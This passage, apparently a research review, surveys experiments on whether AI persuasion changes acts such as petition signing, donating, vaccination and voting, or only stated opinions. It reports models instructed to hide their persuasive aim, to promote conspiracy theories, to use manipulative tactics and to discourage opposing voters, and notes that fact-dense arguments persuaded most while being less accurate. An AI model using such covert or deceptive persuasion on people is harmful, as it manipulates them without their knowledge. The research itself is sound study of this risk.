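# Does AI persuasion change what people do, or only what they say they think?

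## What AI persuasion studies measure

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what people think or do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that produce text and can hold a conversation. In a typical experiment, a person spends a few minutes discussing a conspiracy theory, a policy or a candidate with a model that argues for an assigned side. The person's stated opinion usually shifts towards that side by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by more than ten. Campaigns, health agencies and regulators care about opinions largely because of what people may then do, such as vote, get vaccinated, donate or protest. Most of the experiments don't measure whether people do these things.

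### The standard design

Researchers recruit adults online and pay them to take part. Each participant rates a statement, often from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some participants to a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and the rest to a control group, which talks with a model about something unrelated or has no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. The *persuasive effect* is the average difference in an outcome between the people assigned to the persuasive conversation and the control group. If the first group averages 62 at the end and the control group averages 54, the effect is 8 points. Researchers include a control group because people's answers drift a little when they answer the same question twice.

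In a *survey experiment* like this one, researchers pay people to take part and randomly assign each person a message or conversation. A *field experiment* is also randomised but takes place in people's ordinary surroundings, and it may still measure only opinions. If researchers contact participants again later, they can calculate *retention*, the share of the immediate effect that remains. If an effect of 10 points shrinks to 4 after a month, retention is 40%.

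Studies of AI persuasion can measure three kinds of outcome. An *attitude* is what a person says they believe or favour. A *behavioural intention* is what a person says they will do. For example, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), an election-season study, analysed how likely people said they were to vote. An *act* is something a person does, such as signing a petition, giving money, getting a vaccine or voting. Researchers observe some acts directly but know of others only from people's survey answers.

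Studies of AI persuasion can test three separate claims: that AI changes attitudes, that it changes behaviour, and that it changes behaviour by changing attitudes. Ratings are enough to test the first. To test the second, researchers have to record what people do and compare the groups. The third is harder to test because researchers randomise the conversation but don't directly control the attitude. Suppose people who talk to a chatbot about a food bank come to think better of it and also give more money. The new opinion may have caused the gift, or the chatbot may mostly have prompted people who already liked food banks to give. Getting people who already agree to act, rather than changing the minds of those who don't, is called *mobilisation*.

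A sceptic can accept every attitude result and still raise two objections. First, people who agree with something may not act on it, since acting usually means giving up time, money or standing. Second, a paid study may not reflect ordinary life, where nobody pays people to hear an argument out. Persuasion there depends first on *exposure*, which is whether a person meets a persuasive message at all and stays with it. A study can address one objection without the other, as when a paid study records real donations or a field experiment measures only opinions.

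An outside expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain said that AI persuasion experiments differ from a real campaign in several ways, including that participants are paid, give informed consent and are briefed beforehand. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) still described AI's effect on consequential real-world actions as unclear when they introduced their own petition experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

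### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

This line of work starts with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, condensed each answer into one sentence, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers excluded people who rated it below the midpoint, which left 2,190 believers across two studies.

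The treatment group then argued about the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model received each person's reasons and rating, with an instruction to talk them out of the belief. The control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The conversations lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%. It fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27.4% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint, against 2.4% of the control group. Costello and colleagues followed up with the first study's participants after ten days and two months, and found no significant fading of the effect either time. About a third had dropped out by two months, at nearly the same rate in both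 groups.

The second study also asked about behaviour. Participants said how they would respond to people who promote or believe the theory, and whether they would join a protest for it. The effects are standardised so that items with different answer scales can be compared.

| What participants said they would do | Answer scale | Effect of the AI conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promote the theory | 1 to 3 | 0.39 (0.27 to 0.50) |
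| Ignore or argue against people who believe it | 1 to 5 | 0.42 (0.31 to 0.54) |
| Join a protest in support of it | 1 to 5 | −0.12 (−0.27 to 0.03), not significant |

These items all measure behavioural intentions, and nobody checked whether participants unfollowed anyone. The second item also combines two different responses to believers, ignoring them and arguing with them, though the university's announcement, MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), mentioned only a greater willingness to challenge conspiracy beliefs. The protest item comes closest to measuring political action that takes effort, and the effect on it was weak. Costello and colleagues point out that few people wanted to protest in the first place, so the number had little room to fall.

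Participants in the second study answered these questions about their intentions within minutes of the conversation. The two-month follow-up was part of the first study, and the lasting effect found there was on belief ratings. Whether anyone still intended to unfollow an account two months later is unknown.

The team also tried to measure something closer to behavior. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked the participant whether they wanted to sign it. But many of the petitions didn't oppose the theory. A person who thought the government was hiding aliens, for instance, got a petition for more government transparency about aliens. When outside raters reviewed 404 of the petitions, they judged only 199 to oppose the theory, so the researchers dropped the measure.

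*Science*, which published the paper, has since attached an editorial expression of concern, a notice that the journal is examining a problem. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis, and that a code-merging error had put extra rows into the public dataset. The authors report that a corrected analysis gives results of the same direction, significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating that analysis when it published the notice, so the exact figures may change somewhat. The effect also has support beyond this dataset. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three authors tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the drop in belief persisted in most of them.

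### Arguing for the conspiracy as well as against it

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method works just as well for falsehoods. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. No control group went without persuasion, so the results are changes in belief from before to after. In place of a control group, the researchers relied on earlier work in which people who chatted about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs.

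OpenAI's GPT-4o raised and lowered belief in the theory by similar amounts. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the increase to about 4.6 points, but the decrease was still 11.0 points.

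The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, measured willingness to post about the theory as well as belief in it. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imagined social media post about the theory and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Five language models scored the stance of every post, and human ratings of 150 posts matched the direction of the models' scores 87% of the time. Costello and colleagues counted someone as willing to post for or against the theory if the stated likelihood was above 50.

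Debunking conversations changed participants' willingness to post about a theory much more than promoting conversations did. After debunking, the share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when promoting and lowered it by only 17.1 when debunking, yet its promotion increased the share willing to post in favour by just 8.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Grok 4 showed much the same pattern, and Gemini 3 Pro produced no reliable change. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite instructions to promote them, and willingness to post in favour of them fell.

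Writing a mock post is closer to an act than ticking a scale, because participants produced text that researchers could read. But they did not publish their posts. They only stated how likely they would be to publish them, so the measure as a whole belongs with behavioural intentions. Costello and colleagues chose this design because they did not want to cause people to spread conspiracy theories online.

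They defend the measure on two grounds. Earlier research found that sharing intentions are an informative proxy for real behaviour on social media. And if participants had just been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, the promoting conversations should have changed their posts as they changed their beliefs.

That second argument addresses a general wish to please well, but embarrassment less well. Participants may be happy to show a researcher a post that debunks chemtrails but reluctant to show one that endorses them, regardless of what they would share with friends. The team attributes the asymmetry to caution, since most people do not want to share things that may be false, and doing so can damage their reputation. But a mock post has no audience, so it poses no real risk to reputation. The asymmetry might be larger or smaller with real followers.

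Even so, the experiment bears directly on the claim that AI changes what people do by changing their attitudes. People whose beliefs changed more also tended to change their posting more, as they should if belief drove the posts, but the relationship was loose. The correlation between belief change and change in posting (stance weighted by likelihood of sharing) was 0.41 among people who heard the case for the theory and 0.34 among people who heard the case against. Squaring these figures shows that belief change accounts for roughly 17% and 12% of the variation in posting. Debunking also kept its advantage among participants whose beliefs had not moved towards the model's side at all. Predictions of posting based on the belief ratings would have been badly wrong for the conversations that promoted the theory.

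All participants who heard the case for a theory had a corrective conversation before they left, and in the first two experiments this brought their belief below its starting level. Research ethics more or less requires such a correction, but because of it the study cannot show how long the new belief would have lasted or how it would have affected what people did.

### Political opinions and the one-month follow-up

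Conspiracy theories are an unusual part of public opinion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, covers ordinary politics. In three survey experiments, UK adults held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with 19 language models, covering 707 positions on British political issues.

Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model, and rated the statements again. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to the control group, and an August 2024 version moved it by 8.6. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more than the message did.

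A model's persuasiveness depended above all on how many facts, or claims that sounded like facts, it offered. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models different strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. The facts instruction had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. But under the facts instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

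The researchers tuned all of these methods to change opinions, and none to change what people do. They trained a separate model to pick, at each turn, the reply most likely to shift the listener's opinion, and a version that combined the best methods shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. A conversation full of statistics may be the best way to raise an opinion rating but a mediocre way to get a signature, and opinion ratings can't show whether that is the case.

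The effects also faded. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. That is still a real change in opinion, but Costello, Pennycook and Rand found an effect that had not diminished after two months. The difference may be due to the task, since their participants heard rebuttals of their own evidence for a theory they had picked themselves, while the British participants heard arguments on issues the researchers had picked. No experiment here varied the task directly. The smaller remaining effect is the relevant one for acts that come weeks after the conversation, as a vote often does.

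Several of the authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the institute added its own caution about the results. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* notes that the most effective persuasion came from long, fact-dense discussions, and that it remains unclear how far people would hold such discussions voluntarily outside a survey. The paper calls this a critical bottleneck. Participants could collect their fixed fee after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. However, they had already agreed to a paid session and had the chat window open, so their willingness to continue a political argument with a machine provides little evidence of how many people would start one.

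## Petitions, donations and vaccinations: studies that recorded acts

Some studies have gone beyond opinion ratings and recorded whether people signed a petition, gave money or had a child vaccinated. The largest are two petition experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran with 14,779 UK adults in September 2025 and March 2026.

### Signing a real petition

The researchers assigned each participant one of eight real petitions from organisations such as the Woodland Trust, Liberty and the Electoral Reform Society. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation on 7-point scales. Most then talked for about seven minutes with a leading model that had been told to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth, the control group, chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

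Everyone could then sign. To do so, they had to go to a separate page, enter their first and last name and email address, agree to receive the organisation's emails, and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, so signing was an observed act.

The persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. It's hard to say why the effect was larger in the second experiment, because two of its four models were newer, and most of its instructions and two of its petitions were new.

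The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. The persuasion group gave 8p more on average. They also made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that earned money for the organisation, but this result is not statistically significant when the child poverty petition is excluded. When they could switch the money they had raised to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation. In the second experiment, the persuasion group were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisation.

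These results support the claim that AI changes what people do, at least when the act takes little effort. Signing a petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted email. People signed during a paid session, with the petition in front of them, and some may have done so to please the researchers, although giving out an email address to be polite is a bigger step than slightly changing a rating.

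### Do the conversations that change minds also get signatures?

The first experiment tested five models with three kinds of instruction each, for 15 persuasive conditions. The second compared eight strategies. For each condition, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated its effects on support for the petition and on signing. If AI gets signatures by changing attitudes, the conditions that shift attitudes most should tend to collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was significant. The researchers concluded that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour.

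Both correlations are small, but they come from only 15 and 8 data points. A 95% interval measures the resulting uncertainty. The standard method converts the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* conditions. It then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two endpoints back to correlations.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
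|---|---|---|
| Conditions (*n*) | 15 | 8 |
| Correlation (*r*) | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Standard error of *z* | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Interval for *z* | −0.52 to 0.62 | −0.69 to 1.06 |
| Interval for *r* | −0.47 to 0.55 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

The data are therefore consistent with a moderate negative link, no link, or a sizeable positive one. With 15 conditions, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with eight, about 0.71.

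Noise also pulls correlations towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had roughly 430 people, so each signing estimate is uncertain by about four points either way. The second experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy, but the strategies' effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. Their effects on petition support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The differences in signing weren't all noise, since the test for them gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, where chance alone would give about 7. This suggests that noise made up roughly a third of the spread, enough to shrink a true correlation by about a sixth. Noise in the attitude estimates would shrink it further.

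The correlations also compare persuasive conversations only with one another. Both support and signing rose in the persuasion group relative to the control group. An attitude change common to all the strategies could have produced some of the signatures, and a correlation across strategies wouldn't detect it.

The better evidence for a gap between attitudes and acts comes from instructing the AI to give facts about the issue, which had changed opinions most in the group's earlier work. In the first experiment, this instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion instructions, but it raised signing by about the same amount (12 percentage points, compared with 13). In the second, it changed attitudes more than any other strategy but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with an average of about 20 for the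 others. The researchers had preregistered this comparison for the second experiment before collecting the data.

Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. Leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A version that could use every strategy raised it most, by 23.7.

The strategy that was high on attitudes and low on signing also lowered the overall correlation, which must have been higher than 0.18 among the other seven strategies. The second experiment may show that one kind of argument works better on opinions than on signatures, while for the rest the two effects are more closely related.

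In the first experiment, conditions in which participants said they learned more had larger effects on attitudes (a correlation of 0.87) but not on petition signing (−0.15). The same calculation gives intervals of about 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.61 to 0.39. These don't overlap, so this contrast is better supported than the near-zero correlation between attitudes and signing. However, learning and attitudes were both self-reported in the same sitting, which may partly explain their correlation.

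So the petition experiments give good reason not to use effects on opinion ratings to choose a strategy for getting signatures, but they don't establish that changes in attitude and changes in signing are unrelated.

### Converting opponents or mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues also split participants by their views before the conversation. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. The researchers interpret the rise in signing among supporters as mobilisation, which may require something other than facts.

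The researchers checked whether the pattern arose because supporters were already near the top of the 7-point scale and had little room to move, and found that it did not. Another objection is harder to dismiss. A person who moves from opposing a petition to being neutral has changed their mind but still has no reason to sign. Signing would then rise mainly among supporters even if attitudes mattered a great deal, because only supporters are close to signing. The analysis was also exploratory. Still, mobilisation is the simplest explanation for extra signatures from people whose opinions barely changed, and a study that measured only opinions would have missed most of the effect.

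Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found other mismatches between beliefs and choices. The Google DeepMind team had Gemini 3 Pro argue for an assigned side in conversations with people in the UK, the US and India. The study had 10,101 participants, including a comparison group that read one-sided flip cards.

- **Public policy:** the model changed more beliefs than the cards did and made more people willing to sign a petition, but it didn't significantly increase donations.
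- **Finance:** it changed beliefs and led more people to stake bonus money on their chosen investment, but it didn't significantly increase requests to see an adviser.
- **Health:** when told to use manipulative tactics, it reversed more people's preferences between two supplements, with no significant effect on either behavioural measure.

The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the petition item recorded only willingness to sign. The money choices are more informative because participants believed they were giving up part of a real bonus. The comparison group also received one-sided arguments, so a null result means only that the model did no better than the cards.

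### Giving money

The clearest evidence on donations comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers and Claude held text conversations with UK adults, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person. Afterwards, each adult could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

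The model raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21p per person, compared with a control group that had a non-political chat. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points, a difference of 14.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking with the model, and those who donated gave more.

The format favored the AI because everyone had to type, and the canvassers couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing before their partner had replied. In the same paper's attitude experiments, an AI limited to human message length and typing speed only tied with coached debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The donation contest didn't include a slowed-down AI, so nobody knows how much of the gap came from speed. For judging whether AI can get people to give money, the comparison with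 the control group matters more than the win over the canvassers. The AI's effect in that comparison was large for a gift of up to £1.

About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 bonus and the same choice about donating it. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. The team also recontacted 2,782 people from the attitude experiments five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The team had not preregistered these follow-ups.

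A donation still counts after the feeling that prompted it fades. The follow-ups matter for acts that come months after a single conversation, by which time the remaining effects look small. The researchers didn't test whether a second conversation would have restored the effects.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran experiments in which Americans saw short charity appeals in the style of social media posts and could divide a 10-cent bonus. Appeals by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than those by people trained in behavioural science or by paid lay writers. Since everyone saw appeals, the experiments can't show how much any of them added to giving. Such short appeals may also have much less effect than a conversation.

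The second qualification is that factual arguments can change acts as well as attitudes. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A conversation in which a model made the case for the malaria charity raised donations to it by 45.9% relative to a control conversation, and a written message raised them by 28.7%. The conversation also shifted moral attitudes. Attitudes and acts may have moved together because participants were judging which charity does more good, and evidence is directly relevant to that judgement. Someone who already agrees with a petition faces a different question, which is whether to bother signing it. The model in the canvasser contest also relied on facts, but they were about what a donation would achieve.

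### Vaccinating a child

Vaccination is more demanding than any of these acts. Two trials tested chatbots for parents about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancers. Their results on vaccination seem to conflict.

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, ran a field experiment in ten Chinese schools. They randomised whole classes, and 2,671 parents of unvaccinated girls completed the study. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents with access to the chatbot had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents without it. Most of these parents had only booked. Seventeen girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine, compared with one in the control group. Parents could wait six months or longer for the version most of them preferred, so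 the trial can't show how many bookings led to vaccination.

Attitudes changed little. The share of parents willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it, while confidence in the vaccine rose a little in both. Neither change differed significantly between the groups. Knowledge did change, by 0.7 points on a 10-point test, and so did contact with health professionals. In the chatbot group, 49.1% asked a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the control group.

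Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, compared chatbot conversations with government leaflets among 1,297 parents in the US, the UK and Canada. A conversation with GPT-4o raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale. A version with shorter, chattier replies raised it by 8.4 points, and the leaflets raised it by 13.5. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a significant effect, of 5.9 points. None of the three significantly increased the number of parents who reported a vaccination.

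The trials differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | China | US, UK and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Parents at the start | About 73% willing to vaccinate | Average stated likelihood of 27 out of 100 |
| Access to the chatbot | Two weeks, with a link sent every four days | One session of at least three minutes |
| Practical help | Information on clinics and booking | A pharmacy booking link, in the US only |
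| Comparison group | Usual local promotion | No message, or government leaflets |
| How researchers knew of the act | Records for vaccinations, parents' reports for bookings | Parents' reports of vaccinations |
| Time allowed for the act | Two weeks | 45 days |

Length of access probably matters less than it seems. The typical user in China logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as the minimum in the other trial. But parents in China could choose when to use the chatbot, and they kept receiving links. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have raised interest in the vaccine on their own. The control group got neither the reminders nor the chatbot's booking information, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effects of those two things.

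The parents' starting point may be the most important difference. Most of the Chinese parents were already willing but hadn't acted, and mobilisation can work on people in that position. Most of the other parents were reluctant, and someone who moves from 27 to 39 out of 100 after a conversation will still probably do nothing. This fits the petition results, but it doesn't prove that the Chinese parents' attitudes played no part. The trial recorded parents only as willing or not, so it would not have detected a move from "willing" to "strongly willing".

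The second trial does not show that chatbots fail to increase vaccination either. Sehgal and colleagues recruited about 324 parents per group instead of the planned 431, and they warn that this may have hidden real differences. For the standard chatbot, the odds of a reported vaccination by day 45 were 1.72 times those in the group that got no message, with an interval from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes both a slight reduction and a tripling of the odds. Of the 893 parents who responded at day 45, 82 reported a vaccination. At that rate, odds 1.72 times as high would mean four or five more reported vaccinations per hundred parents, close to the 5.3-point gap in China. The estimates for donations to an immunisation charity and for clicks on the booking link were also too imprecise to be conclusive.

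The trial gives stronger evidence on what AI adds to existing materials. Its chatbots did no better than the leaflets at changing intentions. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a similar result from a much larger trial of 7,368 Americans. A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, while a brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, not significantly less. That trial measured only intentions. Hou and colleagues had no leaflet group, so a web page with the same booking information, sent every four days, might have produced many of the same appointments.

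## Votes, campaigns and the problem of reaching people

People sign a petition or give away a bonus minutes after the conversation, but a vote usually comes weeks later, after many other messages. Votes are also secret. Researchers in the United States can use public records to check who voted, but they have to rely on what people tell them or on results for whole precincts to find out which candidate people chose.

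### Chatbots that argued for candidates

Lin and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in choosing a president. They then had a three-round conversation with a model randomly assigned to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers also instructed the model to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

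In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The candidate experiments had no neutral control group, so the main estimate compares people who talked with opposing models. The two groups' preferences ended up 2.9 points further apart in the US and about 10 points further apart in Canada and Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two models, so the effect of one alone would be smaller. When the researchers told the models to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

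The experiments measured voting intentions, not turnout or votes cast. Participants rated how likely they were to vote and said whom they would choose if the election took place that day. In the US, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a pro-Harris conversation than after a pro-Trump one. The share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher after a pro-Trump conversation. The corresponding differences in Canada and Poland ranged from about 6 to 10 points.

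In the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a peer reviewer raised the lack of data on real behaviour. Rand replied that the team had debriefed participants before the election to avoid affecting how they voted. Because of that debriefing, a later check of turnout records would reveal little about the effects of an undisclosed campaign.

More than a month after the US conversations, 84% of participants answered a second survey. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the immediate change in candidate preference remained. They based this on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later change, which they acknowledge is a correlation. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly gives a lower figure, 26%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The follow-up had fewer people and a smaller effect to detect,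 so this doesn't show that the effect had vanished. The share saying they would vote for Harris was still 3.0 points higher in the pro-Harris group (95% interval 0.4 to 5.5), but there was no such difference for Trump.

It is also unclear how suspicious participants were. The researchers told the Americans that the AI was neutral, but the publisher's press release, in Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People may be more distrustful of a chatbot that openly works for a campaign.

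### Why political scientists doubt that votes follow

Many political scientists think campaigns change few votes, a view known as "minimal effects". In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found persuasion in two unusual situations. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. In the other, campaigns contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately. That early effect later faded.

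The AI experiments also measured most of their effects straight away, so a sceptic would expect them to find an effect and much of it to fade. But none of the 49 field experiments used a chatbot that could answer a voter's objections, and an average effect of zero doesn't rule out a small effect in a close race.

One likely reason for minimal effects is that voters in a general election already know a lot about the candidates and usually favour a party. Rand and his co-authors similarly suggest that their American result was smaller because people had already heard a great deal about Trump. Their experiment on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. In that experiment, 501 people discussed the measure with a model. Among those without strong views, support was 23 points higher after a conversation with a model arguing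 for the measure than after one with a model arguing against it. If AI does change votes, the effect seems more likely to show up in votes on ballot measures and little-known local candidates than in a presidential race.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter has to *receive* a message (exposure) before deciding whether to *accept* it. Survey experiments mostly test acceptance.

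The team first compared acceptance. In one experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained after five weeks. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds. This direct comparison contrasts with AIhub's description of the 3.9-point shift among Trump voters as roughly four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020.

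Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of getting people to receive the message. They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot, first offering no payment and then offering $1. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. Dividing the cost of one exposure by its assumed lasting effect gives the cost per persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost of one exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
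|---|---|---|---|
| Non-skippable YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta recruits | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid Meta recruits | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support the tuition policy and still supports it five weeks later. The paper sometimes calls this a vote, but the researchers did not measure voting.

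The chatbot's advantage also depends on how the effects in the third column were chosen. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect in a survey experiment would remain in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The team counted 1% of the ads' effect but 100% of the chatbot's. At 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would cost about $340 to $530.

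Some difference in treatment is reasonable, since a person typing replies to a chatbot is paying attention and a person waiting for a video may not be. But the conversations suggested that the Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people recruited through Meta. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, so their estimate doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper than ads.

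Chatbots were also harder to use on a large scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that reached all of them and persuaded 5% would persuade only 5,500 people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) likewise argues that survey experiments probably overstate the risk, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

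### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 midterms, some campaigns used AI systems to text voters instead of waiting for voters to find a chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that draw on campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite being "personally pretty against AI". CBS News reports that early research suggests the approach can work, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested text messages or recorded votes.

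Figures from three sources give an idea of how many voters engage:

- **Wisconsin:** a Democratic-aligned group used a service called Convos to message more than 1 million voters in a state Supreme Court race. It had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about 1%, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.
- **A texting vendor:** NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gives a vendor's figures of 5–10% of people replying, with 10–20% of those exchanging ten or more texts. That would be 0.5–2% of everyone contacted.
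- **A midterm campaign:** 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. That would be 0.2–0.3% of everyone contacted.

Chris Taylor, the candidate the Wisconsin group supported, won by a large margin. There was no comparison group, so her win doesn't show whether the texts helped.

### How many votes might a million texts change?

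The steps from a text to a vote can be written as a product:

votes changed = people contacted × share who engage × effect × retention × share who vote accordingly

The *effect* is the change in the share of people who say they would vote for the candidate. The last term allows for people who still prefer the candidate on election day but don't vote. The example below uses Wisconsin's response rate and the American results for stated vote choice and retention of candidate preference. It treats the before-and-after change in vote choice as the effect because there was no control group.

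| Step | Assumption | Basis | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,000,000 | Wisconsin campaign | 1,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 1% | Wisconsin campaign | 10,000 |
| Effect | 2 percentage points | Pro-Harris conversations | 200 |
| Retention | One third | One-month follow-up | 67 |
| Share who vote accordingly | 80% | Guess | 53 |

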